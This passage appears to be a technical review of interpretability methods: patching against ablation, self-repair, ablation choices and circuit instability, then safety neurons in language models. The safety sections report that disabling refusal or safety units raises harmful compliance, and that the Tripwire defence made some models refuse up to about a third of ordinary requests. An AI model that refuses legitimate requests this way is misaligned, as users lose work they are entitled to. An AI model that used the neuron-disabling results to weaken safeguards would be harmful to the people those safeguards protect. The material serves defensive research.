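Patching and ablation can disagree even when researchers do both correctly, because patching tests whether restoring a part's activation is enough to bring a behaviour back, while ablation tests whether the behaviour survives without that part.

Suppose a model's output depends on two neurons, and is 1 when the model shows some behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. Both neurons have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The table shows what happens to the output when a researcher intervenes on neuron 1 alone.

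| How the output depends on the neurons | Restore neuron 1 in the corrupted run | Ablate neuron 1 in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (output is the larger activation) | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Both are needed (output is the smaller activation) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| They add up (output is the average) | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |

Testing neuron 2 would give the same results. If either neuron is enough, patching makes each look fully responsible, while ablation makes each look irrelevant. If both are needed, the results are reversed. The two experiments agree only in the additive case.

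### Two directions of patching

In this example, ablating neuron 1 is the same as copying its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. So part of the disagreement comes from the direction of patching. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, as causal tracing does, and noising does the reverse. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) credits Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) with tracing the difference between their results to "either" and "both" arrangements like those in the table.

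Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the gap has a more general cause. In the notation used earlier, with $x_1$ as the clean prompt and $x_0$ as the corrupted one, the two effects of a part $i$ are

$$D_i = M\big(x_0;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i(x_1)\big) - M(x_0), \qquad N_i = M(x_1) - M\big(x_1;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i(x_0)\big).$$

The interaction, $N_i - D_i$, is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the table, it is −1 when either neuron alone is enough, +1 when both are needed, and 0 when their effects add. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear. It can be large only if that computation is strongly nonlinear and both the part's activation and the rest of the model's activations change a lot between the prompts.

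The choice of prompts affects how well the two directions agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effect in each direction and compared the rankings. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Very similar prompts make the results agree, but they can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the small difference between them.

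Neither noising nor denoising finds every head in the IOI circuit. Noising the backup name movers has little effect because the main name movers are still working. Denoising the duplicate-token and previous-token heads has almost no effect because their signals matter only when other heads are active too.

Scores for single parts also don't predict the effect of ablating a group. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop from ablating only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Some benchmarks for circuit searches hide this problem because they use transformers compiled from short programs rather than trained. For 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction between the transformer's parts.

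### Contrast and level

Interaction isn't the whole explanation, because patching and ablation can disagree even when all contributions simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for an idealized model of a single block. The model gives answer A when the score

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

is positive and answer B when it is negative. Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activation of part $i$ on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is how strongly that activation pushes the score, and $s_0(x)$ stands for everything else. Take a prompt $x_A$ that gets answer A and a prompt $x_B$ that gets answer B. The two interventions change the score on $x_B$ by

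$$\text{patching from } x_A:\ \ \beta_i\big[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big], \qquad \text{ablation}:\ \ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

Patching depends on how much the part's activations differ between the two prompts, while ablation depends only on the part's activation level on one of them. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

For example, suppose $s_0$ is zero and two parts with $\beta = 1$ each have an activation of 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$. The score is 2 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$. Patching one part adds 1.5, which raises the score on $x_B$ to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating one part adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. The reverse can happen with a part whose activation is −3 on both prompts. Patching it doesn't change the score, but ablating it adds 3.

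In this model, the disagreement comes from the replacement value. Replacing the activation with its average over the two prompts, instead of with zero, would change the score by exactly half as much as patching does, so the two methods would rank the parts identically.

The proof assumes that the output is a linear function of the contributions and that removing one part leaves the others unchanged. The second assumption fails in real transformers because an MLP block's input includes the output of earlier attention heads. Khemais derives the resulting error for one head and the MLP block in the same layer.

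Khemais also tested the theory on small transformers trained on an artificial lookup task. Each prompt lists three keys with their values, followed by a marker and a token. One marker means the token is the key to look up, and the other means it is a code for the key. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but with that block's contribution ablated, the network still answered 57% of the tested prompts correctly.

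A single ablation can be misleading. In another network, two ablations that included the same attention head would each, on their own, have suggested a different role for it. When Khemais ablated only the head, the network decoded plain keys as if they were codes on 93% of the test prompts, while its answers to coded keys remained 96% correct. When Khemais also ablated the MLP block in the same layer, the network instead treated coded keys as plain on 98% of prompts and handled plain keys almost perfectly.

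When Khemais tested all 39 possible ablations, the additive model's predictions were right less often as the interaction grew larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). This relationship is weaker than the clear cutoff Khemais at first seemed to find in 14 ablations, a size of interaction above which the predictions failed. That cutoff did not hold up across all 39.

### Later parts compensate

Ablating a layer should do at least as much damage as removing its direct contribution to the answer, because it should also impair later layers that rely on its output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablation often did less damage than that in a 7-billion-parameter language model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, the researchers measured how much its output directly raised the logit (the raw score) of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output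 with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

To find out why the fall was so small, they compared the later layers before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

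The second kind of change can look like repair although nothing has taken over the ablated part's role. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose one part adds 1 to an answer's logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier part removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A researcher who expected a fall of 1 would conclude that the model had repaired 70% of the damage.

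Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right answer's logit even rose after the ablation.

Part of the effect comes from normalization. Before computing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head's contribution usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

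A few neurons often account for much of the remaining compensation, but they differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens with the most self-repair in the last MLP block. No neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of those tokens. A neuron's measured importance can therefore depend on the prompt and on which other part of the model the researcher has removed.

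Similar adjustments happen without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The effect appears in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, and is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. An ablation in these models therefore removes both a contribution and some of the correction that would have followed. GPT-2, which is used in much of the research on circuits, doesn't show this pattern, so its ablation results may not be a good guide to newer models.

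True backups are harder to detect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

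Gong and colleagues proved that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the model is damaged. The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already.

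### What to put in the part's place

Ablation can mean several different operations. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 4 to 6 and averages 5. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which changes it by about 5 on every prompt, and the damage may come mostly from losing a constant that later layers rely on. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which changes it by at most 1 and removes only the variation between prompts. A neuron could therefore look essential under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation without either result being wrong.

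Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another prompt. This value is realistic, but the result depends on which other prompt is used, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacements for each prompt. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, replaces the activation with the constant that minimizes the model's average error. This avoids counting the harm from a badly chosen constant as evidence that the component matters.

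Even a realistic replacement can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never learned to handle such states and may respond erratically. Zero ablation is the riskiest because it changes the norm of the residual stream most. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a head that contributed to the right answer could raise that answer's logit because normalization amplified everything else. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

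A part of a model may matter because it carries content that the task needs, or because the computation degrades without it. To separate these roles, Guo and Du (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare the effect of replacing a part's activation with a matched one to the effect of setting it to zero. In GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found early layers that carry content for factual recall and that standard importance scores underestimate.

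The choice doesn't always matter, as Li and Subramani's matching results with zero and mean ablation show, but each study has to check.

### Patching a direction the model doesn't use

Researchers sometimes patch a direction across many neurons instead of whole activations, especially when they suspect the neurons are polysemantic. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this kind of patching can change the model's behaviour through a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't use on the prompts being studied.

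In a small example, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but does not affect any later layer. Neuron 2 determines the output, but its activation is 0 on both prompts. The output is therefore 0 on both, and neither neuron explains any difference in behaviour.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights both neurons equally, from prompt A into the run on prompt B. The activations on B are (−1, 0), and matching A's value along this direction means adding (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), so neuron 2 is now active and the output changes from 0 to 1. The direction's value differs between the two prompts because of neuron 1, which carries the information but doesn't affect the output. The patch changes the output by activating neuron 2, which doesn't carry the information, and this makes the direction appear to control the behaviour.

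Ablating the direction would also change the output, so the usual tests of necessity and sufficiency would not reveal the problem. Patching whole neurons would reveal it, because copying neuron 1, neuron 2 or both from prompt A leaves the output at 0. Claims about single neurons are therefore less prone to this error than claims about directions, especially when a researcher has searched many directions for the one with the largest effect.

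In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers sensible explanations, and that their examples from real models resulted from how they trained and evaluated the directions. The two are hard to distinguish. If neuron 2 carries the same information on other prompts, the direction may belong to a real mechanism that is inactive on these ones. Even then, the experiment wouldn't show how the model produces its behaviour on the tested prompts.

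### How large the disagreements are

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that attribution and patching disagreed in two 32-layer reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. Each model's final score is a weighted sum over the residual stream, so it divides exactly into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP blocks. Nadaf ranked these 64 components by contribution and by the effect of patching in their activations from a worse response. The mean correlation between the two rankings was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so a large contribution did not predict a large patching effect.

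In one comparison, the last three MLP blocks contributed most to the score but had almost no patching effect. The first MLP block had by far the largest patching effect, which is easy to explain because an early block can influence everything after it without contributing much directly.

Nadaf attributes the weak effect of the late blocks to redundancy, but the last block has no later layer to compensate for it. A simpler explanation is that the last block may add a large but nearly equal amount to the score for both responses, so swapping it would change little. The correlations are also imprecise, because each comes from a single pair of responses. The study compares patching with attribution, so it doesn't measure disagreement between patching and ablation.

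Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could also greatly alter the faithfulness score of a whole circuit. They concluded that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. This is consistent with the mixed results for the IOI circuit, whose fit to the model looked good or poor depending partly on which activations replaced those outside the circuit.

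### Varying every choice at once

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 circuit-discovery analyses of GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, using different combinations of search objective, ablation method, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and prompt sample. Every option came from a published implementation. Only 7,561 analyses produced a circuit that met the study's criteria.

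Mahale then converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The main version states whether the circuit is mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed, which allows nine different statements. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree about the statement. With $m_s$ of the $N$ analyses leading to statement $s$, it equals

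$$F = 1 - \sum_s \frac{m_s}{N}\cdot\frac{m_s-1}{N-1}.$$

If 60 of 100 analyses led to one statement and 40 to another, the flip rate would be 48%.

The measured rate was 73.2%. The most common account, given in 41% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, given in 28%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. These two accounts of the same behaviour in the same model contradict each other.

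But the flip rate measures disagreement between descriptions, and much of that disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the statement mentions size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. It was 27.1% when the statement mentioned only the layers. Size also limits how much two circuits can overlap. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, but a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard index of just 0.001 with it.

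The lower figure can also be misleading because its average includes sizes at which disagreement never occurred. The table compares flip rates for the discovered circuits with those for randomly chosen connections.

| Connections in the circuit | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
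| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Across all sizes, discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than random ones (73.2% against 67.7%). Mahale shows that this comparison is unfair, and reports that the order reverses at fixed size, with 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. However, the discovered circuits were more stable only up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000, the random circuits were more stable, because a large random selection touches nearly every component and so always fits the same description. That kind of stability is not evidence of how the model works. The smaller circuits are the useful ones to compare, because there the searches clearly found something better than chance but still led to different statements about half the time.

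No single choice explains the disagreement. Using the same evaluation metric lowered the overall flip rate to 59.4%, the largest reduction from fixing any one option. Using the same ablation method lowered it only to 70.1%. But the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, so these choices still strongly affected what the searches found. Drawing a new sample of prompts barely changed the statements.

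Mahale also tested whether the circuits were different versions of the same mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for circuits in a copying task. If they were, one might expect them to succeed and fail on the same examples, but their agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). This rules out the circuits being interchangeable in every detail. It is weaker evidence that their mechanisms differ, because the smallest circuits did little better than guessing and the largest were about 95% accurate, which left few errors to compare. Two circuits could also share a mechanism but make unrelated mistakes on borderline examples.

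The 73.2% figure comes from one model and one task, and more than half of the circuits behind it came from one of the four evaluation metrics, because most candidates failed under the other three. It is therefore not a failure rate for circuits in general, but it does show that a researcher who reports one circuit from one set of options may be describing those options as much as the model.

### Reading the results together

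Patching and ablation are more informative together than either is alone. The table assumes that the patching copies clean activations into a corrupted run.

| Restoring the part | Ablating the part | Possible explanations | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour returns | Behaviour fails | The part carries the relevant difference and the model needs it on these prompts | Control sets, new prompts and other behaviours |
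| Behaviour returns | Little change | Another part can do the same job, later parts compensate, or the part's level is low on the tested prompt | Ablate it together with suspected backups; hold later parts fixed |
| Little change | Behaviour fails | The part works only with others, supports many behaviours, or has an unrealistic replacement value | Restore it with other parts; use mean or resampled ablation |
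| Little change | Little change | The part is irrelevant, a dormant backup, or one of many small contributors | Ablate it again after removing the main parts; test larger groups |

Even agreement in the top row doesn't make the location unique, as Joshi and colleagues caution about ablation results in general.

The second row needs particular care because a researcher can use redundancy to excuse any failed ablation. If suppressing a set of hallucination neurons hardly changes a model's accuracy, backups might have taken over their role, or the neurons might have had no such role. The IOI researchers had evidence for backups because they identified the backup heads and showed that removing them along with the main heads caused much more damage. Without a test like that, a failed ablation counts against the claim that the neurons are necessary.

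## Does locating a behaviour tell us where to intervene for safety?

The main neuron-level claim about safety is that a chatbot's harmless behaviour depends on a small set of "safety neurons". Chen, Wang and colleagues found such sets by comparing models before and after safety training (*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2024). A developer who trusts the claim could monitor these neurons, strengthen them against attacks, or protect them during later training. But a correctly identified location may not be the best place to intervene, and intervening somewhere with no special role in the behaviour can also work.

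### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Chen and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones. The training adjusted only multipliers on activations in the MLP blocks and left each neuron's input weights and output vector unchanged. A neuron therefore has the same meaning before and after safety training, which avoids the problem of matching neurons between separately trained models.

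They ran both versions on the same $T$ tokens of generated text and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_i^{\text{after}}(t) - a_i^{\text{before}}(t)\big)^2}.$$

They kept the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, or 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

Most patching experiments measure the effect on one predicted word, but judging safety requires a whole response. For each new token, the researchers therefore ran the safety-trained version on the text so far, copied the selected activations into the earlier version, and used the earlier version to generate the token. A separate model then scored how harmful the finished responses were.

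Chen and colleagues report that patching restored over 90% of the safety performance, while patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The table uses their average scores to show how much of the improvement from safety training the patch reproduced on four sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
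| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

By this measure, the patch reproduced most of the improvement in all twelve cases, but more than 90% of it in only three. The researchers had selected the neurons on a fifth dataset, so the finding replicated on new prompts. The patch hardly changed the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

The experiment shows that a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the effect of this kind of safety training. It is weaker evidence about where safety is located. The training could change only the MLP activations, so its effect had to appear there and not in the attention heads. The search also picks the neurons that training changed most, which makes random neurons an easy comparison, since copying an activation that barely changed can't have much effect.

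Chen and colleagues also report that repeated trials found essentially the same neurons. The method also found many of these neurons when it was applied to helpfulness. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activations produced by helpfulness training, the model became less safe, and when they used the activations from safety training, it became less helpful. A developer who knows only which neurons to change would therefore not know whether a change will make the model safer.

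In a simpler application, a classifier that reads the safety neurons' activations can predict, before the model starts writing, whether its answer will be harmful. Refusing to answer when the classifier predicted harm made the models safer both before and after safety training. This method only requires the neurons to carry information about harm, not to cause the model's behaviour.

### Attention or MLP, shared or separate

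Other studies place safety neurons elsewhere. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* reports that they are mostly in the attention layers, make up less than 1% of a model's parameters and differ between languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, also focus on attention but argue that languages share many safety neurons. Their "neurons" are rows and columns of the attention weight matrices, which are not neurons in the sense used here.

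Zhang and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in English and six other languages, including Thai and Nepali. For each language, they looked for units that matter for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. They disabled the units each language shared with English and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests in the non-English languages.

| Model and test set | Unchanged | Random units disabled | Shared units disabled |
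|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |

The shared units clearly matter, but the paper overstates the damage from disabling them when it calls it comparable to disabling each language's full set. Disabling the full sets raised compliance by 26 to 37 percentage points, while disabling only the shared units raised it by 6 to 12 points. The first range includes English and the second doesn't, but a difference this large suggests that much of the effect comes from units that are not shared.

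The random control matches the number of disabled units but not their influence. Zhang and colleagues selected units partly for their large effect on the model's output, and most random units have little effect. A fairer control would be units that affect the output on ordinary prompts as much as the selected units do. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a stricter test in ten vision-language models. It sets each candidate neuron to an average activation instead of zero and compares the effect with those of 300 control neurons, spread across the layers in the same proportions as the candidates.

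Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, looked for safety neurons in the MLP blocks of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. Increasing the activations of the English safety neurons made answers safer in several other languages, so safety neurons seem to be partly shared across languages. But the sets for different languages overlapped much less when one of the languages had little training data, and models tend to be least safe in those languages.

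### The same neurons matter for mathematics

Before changing safety neurons, a developer needs to know what else they do. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied why models sometimes become less safe after learning to reason better. They identified MLP units associated with refusal and switched them off. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 13.26%, while switching off the same number of random units lowered it by 2.19%. Switching off the refusal units also reduced accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for the random units.

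Compared with the random controls, switching off the selected units had an effect of about 15 points on safety and 11 on mathematics, so the units are not strictly specific to safety. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities share neurons. However, the controls matched the selected units only in number, so some of the damage to mathematics could instead come from switching off strongly active units.

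Their second test doesn't depend on switching anything off. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and measured how much the units' activations shrank on safety prompts ($\delta_s$) and grew on mathematics prompts ($\delta_m$). They combined the two in a score that is high only when both changes are large:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_s\,\delta_m}{\delta_s+\delta_m}.$$

During training, this score rose along with the rate of harmful answers, with an average correlation of 0.65 across four models. The same score computed on random units averaged a correlation of only 0.06. The location therefore helped predict when training would make a model less safe, even though the units weren't specific to safety. The four models' correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.89, but each comes from few checkpoints, so the differences between them may not mean much.

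### Defences that use safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues turned their finding into a training method. They translated safety examples into other languages and updated only the English safety units, less than 0.6% of the parameters. They report that this made the models safer in those languages than competing methods did while preserving general abilities. The choice of units explains this gain only if training the same number of other units works less well. An earlier study of language neurons found that fine-tuning them and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results.

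Liang and colleagues edit the weights directly instead of training them. They argue that amplifying the English neurons isn't enough for some languages because it strengthens an activation pattern that may be the wrong one. They therefore look for a weight change $\Delta W$ that gives harmful requests in those languages roughly the same activations as their English equivalents:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \lVert X_{\text{low}}\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2 .$$

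The rows of $X_{\text{low}}$ are the layer's inputs on harmful requests in the less protected languages, and $D$ is the difference between the English activations and the current ones. The first term rewards closing that difference, the second penalizes changes on harmless requests, $X_{\text{safe}}$, and the third keeps the edit small. A constraint also limits the edit to a few directions. The method reduced successful attacks with little effect on general reasoning. The search for neurons was used only to select which weights the formula could change.

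The most detailed results come from *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a defence that holds selected MLP neurons at their average activation on harmful requests. The model then behaves as if the request were harmful, and an attacker's wording can't lower those activations. To find the neurons, Zhao and colleagues compared activations on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They kept neurons that were significantly more active on the harmful prompts, dropped those also active on general-knowledge questions, and ranked the rest by how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts.

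They tested four models against four kinds of automated attack, with about 2,500 neurons in the three smaller models and 5,000 in the largest. The table gives results first without the defence, then with a detector that applies it only to requests that look harmful, and finally with the defence always on. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Model | Successful attacks | MT-Bench score | Ordinary requests refused |
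|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% / 1.1% / 0.8% | 4.94 / 4.68 / 4.31 | 0% / 2.5% / 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% / 0.5% / 0.3% | 6.60 / 6.48 / 4.84 | 0% / 3.1% / 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% / 2.0% / 1.7% | 7.40 / 7.36 / 5.86 | 0% / 3.8% / 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% / 0.8% / 0.3% | 8.23 / 8.14 / 7.45 | 0% / 3.8% / 17.5% |

This is a clear success as a defence. But both versions change the same neurons in the same way, so the detector is the main reason the first version does little harm to ordinary use. Without the detector, Llama-3.1-8B refused almost a third of ordinary requests. The neurons can reliably trigger refusal, but they aren't specific enough for a developer to leave them switched on.

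Zhao and colleagues call the neurons "statistically certified", but their test shows only that the neurons' average activation differs between two sets of prompts. They acknowledge that this is true of almost every neuron, so the test rules out few candidates. They compared their neurons with larger sets chosen by a probe, which did more damage to ordinary answers. They didn't compare them with random neurons, each held at its own average for harmful prompts, so it's uncertain how much the defence depends on finding the right neurons.

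### Tracing as a guide to editing

Researchers have tested directly whether locating a fact in a model predicts where editing it will work. ROME, which rewrites a fact in a single MLP block, edits the middle layers because causal tracing had shown the largest average effects there. If tracing is a good guide, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places in that layer.

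*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at a layer and then used ROME to insert a false answer there. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest possible increase. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

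At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse, not better, where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit. Tracing places many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in the layers between them also work well for those facts. Tests with other editing methods, models and measures of success also showed no useful relationship between tracing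 results and editing success.

One reason may be that inserting a new answer doesn't require removing the old one. An edit can override a fact at any point between where the model retrieves it and the output. Location might matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous or private knowledge. The researchers therefore also tried erasing facts, amplifying them and two other variants of the task. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, which copied the set-up of causal tracing by adding noise to the subject's name and requiring the edit to restore the right answer. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

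The earlier comparison of sparse autoencoder features with neurons for erasing private information suggests that the kind of unit a developer edits can affect unlearning, even if tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

### Successful edits in random places

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, taking a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Repeating an earlier experiment, they used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a fixed vector to the output of each. This made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure on random heads worked much less well ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which by the usual standards would be good evidence of localization.

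Wang and Veitch suspected that the fixed vectors were a poor test of what each head could do. The method calculates them from the same activations as the probes, so they are likely to be noisy in heads where the probes do badly. They therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. If $\mathbf o$ contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, the edit adds

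$$(\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf o)\,W\mathbf b,$$

where training chooses $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$, and $\mathbf b$ is zero except at the selected heads. The vector $\mathbf b$ sets the direction of the change, and $\mathbf a$ determines its strength for each token.

Trained edits to the 16 located heads worked about as well as edits to all the heads, but edits to random sets of 16 often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as editing the whole model. None of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

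This can happen because all heads write to the same residual stream, so a trained edit can use many of them to send later layers the same signal. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the signal, but not that the edited head normally produces it. The located heads were slightly better only at raising the probability of true answers in multiple-choice questions. The experiment covers one behaviour in one fairly old model, but it shows why researchers need to optimize edits to a random control set as freely as edits to the located set.

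The result is encouraging for a developer who only wants a more truthful model, since intervening at many different places in the model works. It is less encouraging for a developer who wants to monitor truthfulness by watching the located heads, because a change elsewhere in the model could alter the behaviour without affecting those heads.

### Stable steering from an unstable circuit

If many locations work for an intervention, it could be reliable even when the reported location isn't. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its method finds pairs of sparse autoencoder features in different layers that are active together and point in similar directions. The pairs that are more common on prompts showing a behaviour, such as toxic language, than on contrast prompts become the edges of a circuit. To steer the model, the method averages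 the directions of the circuit's features in each layer and adds or subtracts the resulting vector.

When the researchers redrew the prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the circuits changed more than the effect of steering:

| | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges (Jaccard index) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of features (Jaccard index) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
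| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that averaging makes the vector insensitive to which edges are in the circuit. Suppose two searches each find ten features in a layer, with none in common, but any two of the 20 directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The two sets' averages have a similarity of 0.91, because averaging keeps what the directions share and cancels much of the rest.

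For toxicity, however, the overlap between the feature sets is enough to explain the stable vectors. A Jaccard index of 0.86 means that two equally large sets share about 93% of their features. Even if all the feature directions were at right angles, the averages of the two sets would have a cosine similarity of about 0.93, slightly more than the measured 0.90. For sycophancy, the same calculation gives 0.77, well below the measured 0.97, so the vector was more stable than the list of features. Both results come from only two random draws.

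A harsher test used unrelated web text as the contrast prompts for toxicity. The new circuit shared almost no edges with the original (a Jaccard index of 0.07), and the vectors' similarity fell to 0.60. Steering with the new circuit still reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 for the original. In a separate experiment on toxicity in Gemma, replacing the trained autoencoder with a random one shrank the reduction only from 0.075 to 0.062. So reducing toxicity in this model doesn't depend much on finding particular features.

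Steering sycophancy depended much more on the choice of contrast prompts. It had no effect when the prompts were ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions, and even a new set of questions from the same source reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014. If steering works across two random draws, or a different behaviour is easy to steer, a developer still can't assume that steering will work when the prompts change.

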